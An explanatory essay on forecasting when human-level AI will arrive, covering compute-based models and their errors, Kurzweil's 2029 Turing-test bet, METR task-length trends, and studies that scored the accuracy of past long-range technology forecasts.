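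In a survey that defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) mainly as cheap AI that can fully replace human labor, forecasters gave it a 13% chance by 2070. But they also gave a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2050 that AGI exists, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* Different definitions may explain some of the gap. Because the answers change so much with the wording, they are weak evidence for any particular date.

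### What the model got wrong

In 2023 Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy extended Cotra's model to include AI systems that speed up AI research, which moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. Two years later, John Crox compared the assumptions of both models with data Epoch AI had since collected for 2020 to 2025 and with companies' plans for the following years. According to Astral Codex Ten, he found that Cotra and Davidson had been close on spending and the price of computing but had ignored the growing length of training runs, a smaller mistake.

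Their large error was about algorithmic progress. They expected it to make a given amount of computing about 30% more effective each year, but the real figure was about 200%, or a threefold gain. Over ten years, 30% annual growth compounds to a factor of 14, and threefold annual growth to a factor of 59,000.

Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this number than on any other major part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown on image recognition. They found that matching AlexNet, a program from 2012, took 44 times less computing by 2019, a halving every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time because she thought progress on a narrow, well-defined task would be faster than progress toward TAI. Later research suggested that she should have shortened it. Matching an old and fairly easy result leaves little room for improvement, and algorithms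 at the frontier have improved much faster.

With Epoch AI's growth rates, Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 for human-level AI instead of 2043. The essay observes that this matches current opinion, but current opinion is also a forecast, and both could be wrong. No one can tell whether the corrected version works until human-level AI arrives or 2030 passes without it.

One criticism of Cotra's model holds no matter when human-level AI arrives. The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn pointed out in 2022 that Cotra gave a full distribution for the threshold but single values for the price trend and the progress of algorithms. The model therefore understated the uncertainty, and it assigned less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the present median. The growth rate needed its own error range, as it does in price forecasts for individual technologies.

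### Price or spending?

Crox's figures also show how little of the growth comes from falling prices. The computing that goes into the largest training runs grew about 3.6-fold a year. According to Epoch AI, performance per dollar grew 1.49-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. Growth factors multiply, so the fair way to divide the credit is by their logarithms:

ln 1.49 ÷ ln 3.6 = 0.31

Cheaper computing accounts for about 31% of the growth, or 24% to 40% across Epoch AI's 90% interval. The share is 22% with the slower rate for all GPUs from 2006 to 2021. These figures support only a rough range of a fifth to two-fifths, because the periods don't match exactly: the 3.6-fold figure covers 2020 to 2025 and partly reflects companies' plans. The rest of the growth comes from larger budgets and longer training runs.

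If better algorithms count as well, effective computing grew by 3.6 × 3.0, or about 10.7-fold a year, and the price explains only a sixth of that. (Astral Codex Ten also gives 3.6-fold as the total growth that Cotra and Davidson had expected, but Cotra's rates for the years after 2025 multiply to only 2.1 to 2.5.)

The table shows when human-level AI would arrive under each kind of growth, assuming it needs twelve orders of magnitude more effective computing than GPT-3 had in 2020. That figure is roughly the middle of Cotra's distribution.

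| What keeps growing | Growth per year | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar only | 1.49-fold | 69 | 2089 |
| Computing per dollar, budgets and length of runs | 3.6-fold | 22 | 2042 |
| Computing per dollar and algorithms | 4.5-fold | 18 | 2038 |
| All of these | 10.7-fold | 12 | 2032 |

A forecaster who knew the correct threshold and the correct price trend, but ignored everything else, would be more than fifty years late. Forecasts for a $1,000 computer have this problem because they assume a fixed budget, while the companies that build AI increased their budgets.

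Growth in spending can't last, however. Excluding the effect of falling prices, the computing used in the largest training runs grew about 2.4-fold a year. If bigger budgets accounted for all of that growth, the cost of a run would rise from $1 billion to $1 trillion in less than eight years. Longer runs can also add computing only for a while, since a developer who trains for several years ends up with a model built on outdated methods. If human-level AI has not arrived by the time budgets stop growing, the trend slows to the 4.5-fold rate or less, and the remaining progress takes about 60% longer. Algorithms might also improve more slowly, because researchers use large amounts of computing to find and test new ones.

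Forecasts that human-level AI will arrive soon therefore depend mainly on spending and algorithms. The price of computing is the main factor only in forecasts several decades out, where the price trend is least reliable.

### The 2029 bet

Kurzweil's prediction of human-level AI in 2029 has an unusually clear test. In 2002 he bet Mitchell Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. In the Turing test, human judges hold typed conversations with a computer and with people and try to tell which is which. The stake is $20,000, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), and will go to a charity the winner chooses.

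Kurzweil set out strict rules for the test in *A wager on the Turing test* (2002). Three judges each interview the computer for two hours and each of three people for two hours, for 24 hours of interviews in all. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must be at least as high as those of two of the three people. A three-member committee appoints the judges, with one member chosen by each side and a neutral third member.

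These conditions exclude most claims that a program has passed "the Turing test". When people claimed in 2014 that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed, Kurzweil tried it, found it lacking and did not claim victory. He expected a long period of dubious claims before a computer passed.

Kurzweil's chances look good. In October 2025, the 525 forecasters on Barnett's 2020 Metaculus question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, put the probability at 85%. A separate question about a long, adversarial Turing test had a median forecast of May 2029, with a range from November 2026 to October 2033. Kurzweil still holds to 2029 and thinks it may be conservative, according to La Nación's *Es científico, trabajó en Google y predice que en 2029 los humanos*, from May 2026.

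If he wins, he will have been right about the date for the wrong reasons. His hardware forecast for 2023 was about a hundred times too high, and he expected the software to come from studying the brain. According to AI Impacts' summary, he argued that the resolution of brain scans and the size of brain databases were both doubling every year, and that working models would soon follow. The systems that might now win him the bet learned mainly from huge amounts of text, in data centers that cost billions of dollars.

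Kurzweil predicted affordable hardware in 2023 and human-level AI six years later, in 2029. But $1,000 will probably not buy 10^16 operations per second until 2034 to 2039, so the same six-year gap now puts human-level AI at 2040 to 2045. A computer that passes in 2029 would be more than a decade earlier than his method predicts with the correct prices.

He still deserves some credit for publicly naming 2029 in 1999, when many AI researchers would have thought it absurdly soon. A broader version of his claim, that researchers find the necessary methods once they have enough computing, fits what has happened since 2020. But this version would have fit 2019 or 2045 just as well, so success in 2029 would do little to confirm the method that produced the date.

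Winning would also show less than the term "human-level AI" suggests. A machine that can pass for a person in a two-hour conversation may be unable to do most people's jobs, and it might not raise economic growth at all.

### Task length has a threshold too

Because the price of computing is such an indirect measure, some forecasters now extrapolate trends in what AI systems can do. The research organization METR records how long various tasks take a skilled person, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Like the playing-strength trend in chess, this measure includes gains from hardware, budgets and algorithms, so forecasters don't need to separate them.

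METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimates that the length of tasks AI models can handle had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. Other recent estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months. In spring 2026 the best model METR had measured could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, although METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

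To get a date, a forecaster still has to choose a task length that counts as human-level, or as enough to automate AI research. From 16 hours in March 2026, at four months per doubling:

| Required task length | Working hours | Doublings needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 170 | 3.4 | Spring 2027 |
| One year | 2,000 | 7.0 | Mid-2028 |
| Three years | 6,000 | 8.6 | Early 2029 |

In 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, cut the task length he requires from three years to one. That is 1.6 doublings, which take about six months on the trend. At Epoch AI's rate, the same threefold change in a threshold for computing per dollar would move a date by 2.7 years. The choice of threshold affects the date less when the trend is fast, but a fast trend is no evidence that the threshold is right.

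There are sensible arguments for using a short task length as the threshold for human-level AI. Astral Codex Ten points out that few human projects take years without a break, and that most can be divided into shorter pieces. Employees at AI laboratories often leave within a year or so and hand their work to someone else. According to the same essay, the AI Futures team guessed that AI would need to manage tasks of a few weeks to a few months to begin seriously improving itself, but cautioned that the corresponding number on METR's graph might be very different. METR's tasks are self-contained and mostly involve software, and a model that succeeds at half of them still fails at the rest. Employers who need 99% reliability, or who need AI to do work that depends on colleagues and customers, may have to wait much longer than the graph implies.

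FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives later median dates for AGI, 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Both medians assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the experts gave an 80% chance, so the medians without that condition would be later. FRI's definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. An AI system could therefore win Kurzweil's bet and complete year-long software projects before 2030 without meeting that definition.

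## How have dated forecasts of this kind been scored?

Kurzweil counts 86% of his forecasts for 2009 as correct, while volunteers who checked them put the figure between 30% and 42%. His forecasts for 2019 did worse, with only about a quarter true or partly true. The best evidence for forecasting from falling prices comes from a 1967 list of innovations expected by 2000. About 80% of its computing and communications forecasts came true, compared with half or fewer in every other field, but those forecasts were broad and all had the same distant deadline.

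### Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 and 2019

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil predicted what life would be like in 2009 and 2019 in enough detail for others to check. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the University of Oxford, reported the first large check in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). He divided the forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate each one as true, weakly true, weakly false or false, or to say they could not decide.

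Nine people answered Armstrong's call for volunteers. They rated statements "true" or "weakly true" 42% of the time and "false" or "weakly false" 46% of the time. A separate group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, gave 30% true or weakly true ratings and 57% false or weakly false. Most volunteers rated only some of the statements. The software engineer Dan Luu later counted 506 ratings in Armstrong's group, or about three per statement, so one or two strict judges could have moved the result noticeably.

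Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 for the forecasts about 2019, with 105 statements and 34 volunteers. This time 24 of the volunteers rated every statement, and the group produced 3,078 ratings. About 12% of the ratings were "true", 12% "weakly true", 10% "cannot decide", 15% "weakly false" and 52% "false".

The judges agreed moderately well. They rated each statement from 1 for true to 5 for false, so the standard deviation would be 0 if everyone gave the same rating and 2 if half chose "true" and half chose "false". The average standard deviation across the 105 statements was 0.97. The judges disagreed most, with a standard deviation of 1.7, over whether computing was so widespread that a student without a computer was "rarely an issue". They disagreed next most over whether electronic devices had "fully" replaced spinning disks, presumably because some took "fully" literally and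 others did not.

All the judges agreed on only five statements, and they rated all five false. According to these statements, phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected into the eye, and people could be fooled about whether someone was physically present. Convincing artificial touch would be widely available, and people would use it for medical examinations and sex, often preferring virtual contact even when a partner was nearby. The five were scored as separate errors, but they come largely from one mistaken expectation about virtual reality.

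The highest-rated forecast was that a human underclass would still be an issue. The second-highest was that people would protect their privacy with nearly unbreakable encryption, while databases recorded practically every move they made. Cheap storage helps explain those databases, but neither forecast depended on a particular machine arriving on time.

A commenter on Armstrong's first assessment, writing in 2020, thought that Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but had done much better on software. Computers made from carbon nanotubes showed no sign of arriving. Good speech recognition, live captions on glasses and everyday translation apps had arrived, though only in the previous few years. This is one reader's impression rather than a count, but if it is right, it gives some support to Kurzweil's view that software follows once computing is cheap enough. His worst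 errors concerned displays, artificial touch and new materials, and a curve for computing per dollar doesn't measure progress in any of them.

### How one forecaster gets both 86% and 7%

| Judge | Forecasts | Statements | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, one count | For 2009 | 108 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, another count | For 2009 | 147 | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | For 2009 | 172 | 42% |
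| Youtopia volunteers | For 2009 | 172 | 30% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | For 2019 | 105 | 24% |
| Luu | For various years | 59 | 7% |

The volunteers' figures include forecasts rated "weakly true". Kurzweil's 86% includes 12 forecasts that he considered essentially correct because they were only a year or two late. Without them, his score is 78%, the figure that the futurist Andy Hines quotes.

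The 86% and the 7% come from different sets of forecasts. Kurzweil's 86% covers his forecasts for 2009. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, publicized that figure in an article that cited Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions. Luu graded the list as it stood when Diamandis cited it and found four of 59 forecasts correct, or seven of 62 if he included some borderline cases. The list starts with a voice-operated typewriter due in 1985 and includes forecasts for 2019. It omits Kurzweil's successful chess forecast and several failed ones about life expectancy.

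Kurzweil and Armstrong's volunteers did grade the same set of forecasts, those for 2009, so the gap between their scores of 86% and 42% is more informative. Some of it may come from how they divided the text. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be predominantly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first part false and the second true, which scores 50%, whereas the forecast would be wrong if graded as a single statement.

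Dividing a text into predictions unevenly can raise its score considerably. Suppose a book makes ten groups of four related statements, and five groups come true. Counting every statement gives 20 out of 40, or 50%. Counting each success separately but each failed group as one error gives 20 out of 25, or 80%. There is no evidence that Kurzweil did this, and finer division can't explain the whole gap between his score and the judges'. If Armstrong's 25 extra statements were all false and the judges had otherwise agreed with Kurzweil, his score would have fallen only to 127 out of 172, or 74%.

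The rest must come from different standards or different beliefs about what existed in 2009. Different standards alone could explain the opposite grades for the translating phone. Kurzweil counted it as a success because translation apps were on sale by the end of 2009. Luu marked it wrong because translation was still basically hopeless in 2010, and he thought that even the software of 2022 did little more than help tourists get around.

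Another commenter on Armstrong's assessment suspected that Kurzweil called a product "common" once anyone could buy it, even if it was expensive and few people did. The volunteers may not have heard of some products that existed. A reader suggested showing judges Kurzweil's evidence and then asking them again, which would show how much of the disagreement came from ignorance. Until someone does that, 30% to 42% is a more believable score for 2009 than 86%, because Kurzweil had an interest in grading himself generously and the two groups of volunteers had no similar stake.

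### What Luu thinks went wrong

Luu blames Kurzweil's errors mainly on his habit of expecting exponential or faster growth in almost every field. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to life expectancy every year, and that within ten years it would be adding more than a year every year. According to Luu, the actual gain was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Much of the worldwide gain came from reducing causes of unusually early death, and gains from that source cannot continue at the same rate once those causes are rare.

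Kurzweil had more reason to expect faster growth in computing, because chip makers were beating the industry's own schedule when he wrote. But Luu recalls that engineers already expected the faster pace to be temporary, and that even undergraduate courses taught that smaller transistors would soon stop bringing the usual gains in speed. Kurzweil relied on the shape of the curve and paid too little attention to its causes. A forecaster who asked a chip designer would have given a much wider range of outcomes.

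Patrick Dixon, another futurist whom Luu graded, correctly predicted in *Futurewise* (1998) that telephone lines would get cheaper, but wrongly concluded that homes would have many of them by 2005. He also expected mobile phones and digital technology to spread quickly, which should have made him doubt that families would want so many lines. Luu gave Dixon a score of 10%, the highest of any futurist Luu could score.

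Forecasters with expert knowledge did better in Luu's comparison. The programmer Steve Yegge got about half of nine predictions right, most of them for the following five to ten years. Luu chose Yegge from memory as someone with a good record, which he acknowledges could bias the comparison. The sample is also small, and its horizon is shorter than that of many of Kurzweil's forecasts. Still, it is reasonable to expect people who know what limits a technology to sometimes notice that a trend is about to break.

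Luu's most damaging observation about Kurzweil is that his four successes tended to be safe forecasts, such as that cochlear implants would be widely used in 2019 and that no economic collapse would stop growth. Neither forecast required the law of accelerating returns. A forecaster can therefore make some correct predictions without any of them supporting his method.

### Objections to Luu's grading

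Luu also criticized the way people used Armstrong's results for 2019. The 12% figure for "true" is a share of ratings, not of forecasts, and judges could skip statements. When Luu averaged the ratings for each statement, three of the 105 averages rounded to "true" and 32 to "false".

An average is a strict test, however. If eight of ten judges choose "true" and two choose "false", the average is 1.8, which rounds to "weakly true". A critic who recalculated the results found three true forecasts by Luu's rule, six if at least half the judges had to choose "true", and 14, or 13%, if "true" only had to be the most common answer. Removing nine judges who had skipped many statements did not change these counts. The 12% is therefore close to one reasonable, though generous, count of forecasts. For example, the statement about cochlear implants failed Luu's rule with an average of about 2.5, although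 "true" was the most common answer and Luu himself accepted the statement when he graded the Wikipedia list.

The same critic objected to treating everything other than "true" as false. If someone predicts in 1960 that an unlikely event will happen in 2010 and it happens in 2011, the forecast is technically wrong, but it is far more useful than a forecast of something that never happens. The objection is fair when the score is a single percentage, because both forecasts then count as equally wrong. Luu's strict scoring suits someone who has to act by the stated date, but partial credit is better for someone who only wants to know what is coming.

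In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), Holden Karnofsky rated Kurzweil's record between "mediocre" and "fine". He judged the forecasts too aggressive but with some notable successes. Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had also paid the research group Arb to grade forecasts that three science fiction writers had made in their nonfiction, at least 30 years ahead. Isaac Asimov got 44% right, Arthur C. Clarke 47% and Robert Heinlein 32%.

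Those percentages leave out forecasts that Arb considered ambiguous or near misses. Counting these as wrong lowers the scores to 35%, 40% and 28%. Most of the forecasts had no clear date, so Arb usually assumed the average horizon of the same writer's dated ones. Karnofsky's strictest category includes only difficult technology forecasts with a definite date. In that category, the three writers together had 11 right, seven wrong, and seven ambiguous or near misses. The result is respectable, but the sample is tiny, and the writers were not working from price curves.

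Karnofsky concluded that many past forecasters were overconfident but could still make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of being right. Luu replied that Karnofsky had repeatedly rounded scores up to support his existing view that people should take long-range forecasts about AI seriously. They disagree partly about what to compare the scores with. A 40% success rate is impressive if the forecasts were surprising but poor if they were obvious, and neither had a measure of how surprising Kurzweil's forecasts were in 1999.

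### Were the forecasts right but ten years early?

Some of Kurzweil's defenders say that most of his forecasts for 2009 had come true by 2019, and that he was wrong only about the timing. Anyone who wanted dates would still count these forecasts as misses. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) graded hundreds of forecasts for Open Philanthropy and allowed each an error of 30% of its horizon. That gives three years for a forecast made in 1999 about 2009 and six for one about 2019, so a forecast that came true ten years late would fail in either case.

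Readers could correct for a steady ten-year delay in Kurzweil's forecasts, but the forecasts might instead take twice as long as he expected. His forecasts for 2009 can't distinguish these possibilities, since both put the outcome in 2019, but his forecasts for 2019 can. Those should mostly come true by 2029 if he is always ten years early, and by 2039 if everything takes twice as long. In 2020, one reader of Armstrong's results gave the first possibility a 15% chance and the second 25%, leaving 60% for neither.

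A higher score in 2029 would not be enough to show that the predicted dates were simply about ten years too early. Armstrong noted that most of the statements stay true once they become true, so almost any list of plausible inventions will score better as time passes. Stronger evidence would come from recording the year each statement came true, using definitions fixed beforehand. If the dates were simply ten years too early, the delays would cluster around ten years and few statements would remain false. If the delays ranged from two years to forty, or many inventions never arrived, adding ten years to each date would not fix the method.

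Judges would also have to check why a forecast came true. Kurzweil expected most teaching and most meetings to be remote by 2019. Armstrong's volunteers were told to judge 2019 itself, but one reader pointed out that both forecasts came true in 2020, when the pandemic kept people at home. Better technology made remote meetings possible, but the pandemic caused people to switch that year.

The little evidence available suggests that the delays differ. Speech recognition and translation fit a delay of about ten years fairly well. The affordable hardware that Kurzweil expected in 2023 now looks likely to be 11 to 16 years late. He first predicted that life expectancy would be rising by more than a year per year by 2011. In 2016, 15 years after that prediction, he gave a date of 2029, which is 18 years later than his original date.

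Mullins found that long-range forecasts were equally likely to put events too early or too late. However, her sample includes many forecasts about population, energy and the economy, and she could not calculate a delay for events that had not happened. Her comparison could therefore be missing the most optimistic technology forecasts.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reported how many had come true.

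*Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how Albright asked eight experts with backgrounds in industry and academia to rate each forecast independently. The scale ran from 1 ("Bingo", for a remarkable prediction that had come true) through 2 ("Okay"), 3 ("Not Yet") and 4 ("Oops") to 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?"). About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or lower, which Albright counted as accurate.

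The best-rated forecasts were cheap, high-capacity communication, pervasive business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and a wide range of uses for lasers. The worst-rated were human hibernation (two entries in the book, for short and long periods), nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, and an inexpensive ground-based defense against ballistic missiles.

Hines graded the same list himself and found that 49% of the innovations had clearly occurred by 2000, close to the panel's result. Another 25% had nearly occurred. Counting those would raise the score to 74%, so whether near misses count matters more here than who does the grading.

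Albright then sorted the forecasts into nine fields, including defense, aerospace, materials and health, according to Bell Labs' summary of the study. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were correct, while no other field did better than about 50%. He attributed the difference to trends already visible in 1967, when the technologies behind computers and communications were becoming cheaper and more capable. Lower costs let more people experiment with these technologies, and their contributions helped keep the trends going.

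This is the best evidence that a falling price helps forecasters predict inventions as well as prices. The forecasts looked up to 33 years ahead, outsiders graded them, and the list includes failures. The result is also unlikely to be pure chance, though the numbers are small. The 100 forecasts cover nine fields, an average of about 11 each. If each forecast had a 45% chance of success, a given field of 11 would have at least nine successes about 1.5% of the time, and at least one of the nine fields would do that well about 12% of the time. The 1.5% figure is the better guide if computing was the obvious field to pick in advance, and its falling costs are a reason to think it was.

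But Kahn and Wiener gave all 100 innovations the same deadline. Business use of computers would have counted as a success whether it became pervasive in 1975 or 1999, so the 80% success rate doesn't show whether anyone could have named the right year or even the right decade. Their list also doesn't test forecasts based on when a price will cross a threshold, because they made no such calculation.

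A shared deadline of 2000 also favors forecasts in fields that move faster than expected, because an innovation that arrives early still meets the deadline. The economist John Kay argues that someone in 1966 who extrapolated from past progress in materials, transport, medicines and ways of living would have expected far more than actually happened, and that the Hudson Institute made this mistake. Such a writer would have underestimated the pace only in electronics. Kahn and Wiener may therefore have scored well in computing partly because they underestimated its pace.

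Kay's point also limits how far a forecaster can use Albright's advice to look for sustained trends. Transport and medicine also had impressive trends behind them in 1966. Kahn and Wiener had to guess which trends would last, while Albright already knew by 2002. They could have noticed, though, that computing costs were falling year after year across many products. That makes computing a sensible field to bet on, but it doesn't guarantee that costs will keep falling for another 33 years.

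Kahn and Wiener's computing forecasts were also unusually easy to satisfy. They predicted that businesses would use computers widely, while Kurzweil, writing 32 years later, predicted specific devices and habits. Only about a quarter of Kurzweil's statements for 2019 were even partly true, although he looked just 20 years ahead and computing per dollar had been growing for much longer by the time he wrote. The comparison is rough because the two lists had different judges and covered different subjects, but it is consistent with the record of Gordon Bell, who predicted new classes of computer much more successfully than particular products.

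Kahn and Wiener were too confident overall. They wrote that they would probably agree with about 90% to 95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser considers whether they meant something weaker, but he points to a second list in the same book, of 25 innovations they called less likely. They described those as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five", which means probabilities between 17% and 83%. So they must have given the hundred innovations on the main list probabilities above 83%. The share that came true was close to that level in computing and communications, but only about half that level across the whole list.

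### What makes long-range forecasts hard to score

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for studies of how accurate forecasts are over ten years or more. He learned little from most of them, often because the original forecasts were too vague. In 1964, for example, forecasters expected a central data storage facility with "wide access" to be operating between 1971 and 1991. The network that became the internet grew steadily from the late 1960s. Because "wide access" was undefined, a grader could say the forecast came true in different decades, depending on whether the phrase means thousands, millions or billions of users.

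Precise forecasts can also be hard to check. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over at about 232 million in 2000. When researchers looked for the true figure, they found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over. Price forecasts are similarly hard to check when sources define a cost differently, as in the dispute over when the $1,000 genome arrived.

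Few of the forecasters stated how confident they were. Someone who gets half of their forecasts right has done well if they gave each a 50% chance, but badly if they gave each 90%. Most studies also lack a baseline, such as a simple extension of past data or a poll taken when the forecasts were made. Without one, a high score may only mean that the forecaster chose easy questions. According to Luu, the economist Bryan Caplan has won all 23 of the public bets he has reported, mostly by betting against people who expected something dramatic. That takes good judgment, but it would rarely help anyone predict a major invention before it was nearly finished.

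Muehlhauser adds that forecasters had little reason to try hard when nobody planned to check the results. When one method scores better than another, researchers can't easily tell why, because they rarely assign methods to forecasters at random. For example, Albright attributes the success of computing forecasts to falling costs. Those probably helped, but computing might also have had better-informed forecasters or more loosely worded forecasts.

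Mullins tried to do better in a study commissioned by Muehlhauser. Her team took 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000 and could verify 435 of them. After removing 12 outliers, they found that forecasts based on trends were more accurate than those based on expert opinion. This supports using trends in general, but many of the forecasts concerned quantities such as population, which are more like the price of computing than the invention of a new machine. Her result is also not fully independent of Albright's, because her sources included Kahn and Wiener's *The Year 2000*.

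Mullins found no difference in accuracy between forecasts of ten years, 11 to 20 years and more than 20 years. Her scoring rule may explain that, because the allowed error grows with the horizon, from three years for a ten-year forecast to nine for a 30-year forecast. An earlier study by the same firm, limited to technology, found that forecasts of more than ten years were less accurate than shorter ones. Mullins also reported that every method beat uninformed guessing, but Muehlhauser did not find her model of a random guess convincing. Mullins's team could not build a model that predicted which forecasts would succeed.

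The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided many of these problems by asking experts questions with fixed answers, such as whether a country's defense spending would rise, fall or stay about the same. The experts' accuracy declined toward chance at horizons of around three to five years, though Muehlhauser found the decline smaller than others' descriptions had led him to assume. Tetlock's questions concerned politics and economics, which often lack a trend as steady as the one in computing per dollar.

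Newer research on economic data tests error ranges instead of counting hits. Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, compared six statistical models on ten economic measures from multiple countries. In a version of the paper that covers five measures, they ran hindcasts up to 50 years ahead and checked how often the outcome fell within a range that should contain it 68% of the time. For growth in income per person, inflation and growth in labor productivity, several models came close to 68% in the median country, although results varied considerably between countries. Forecasters can give roughly accurate error ranges for some broad measures decades ahead, but the models need long annual records, which are not available for an invention that does not yet exist.
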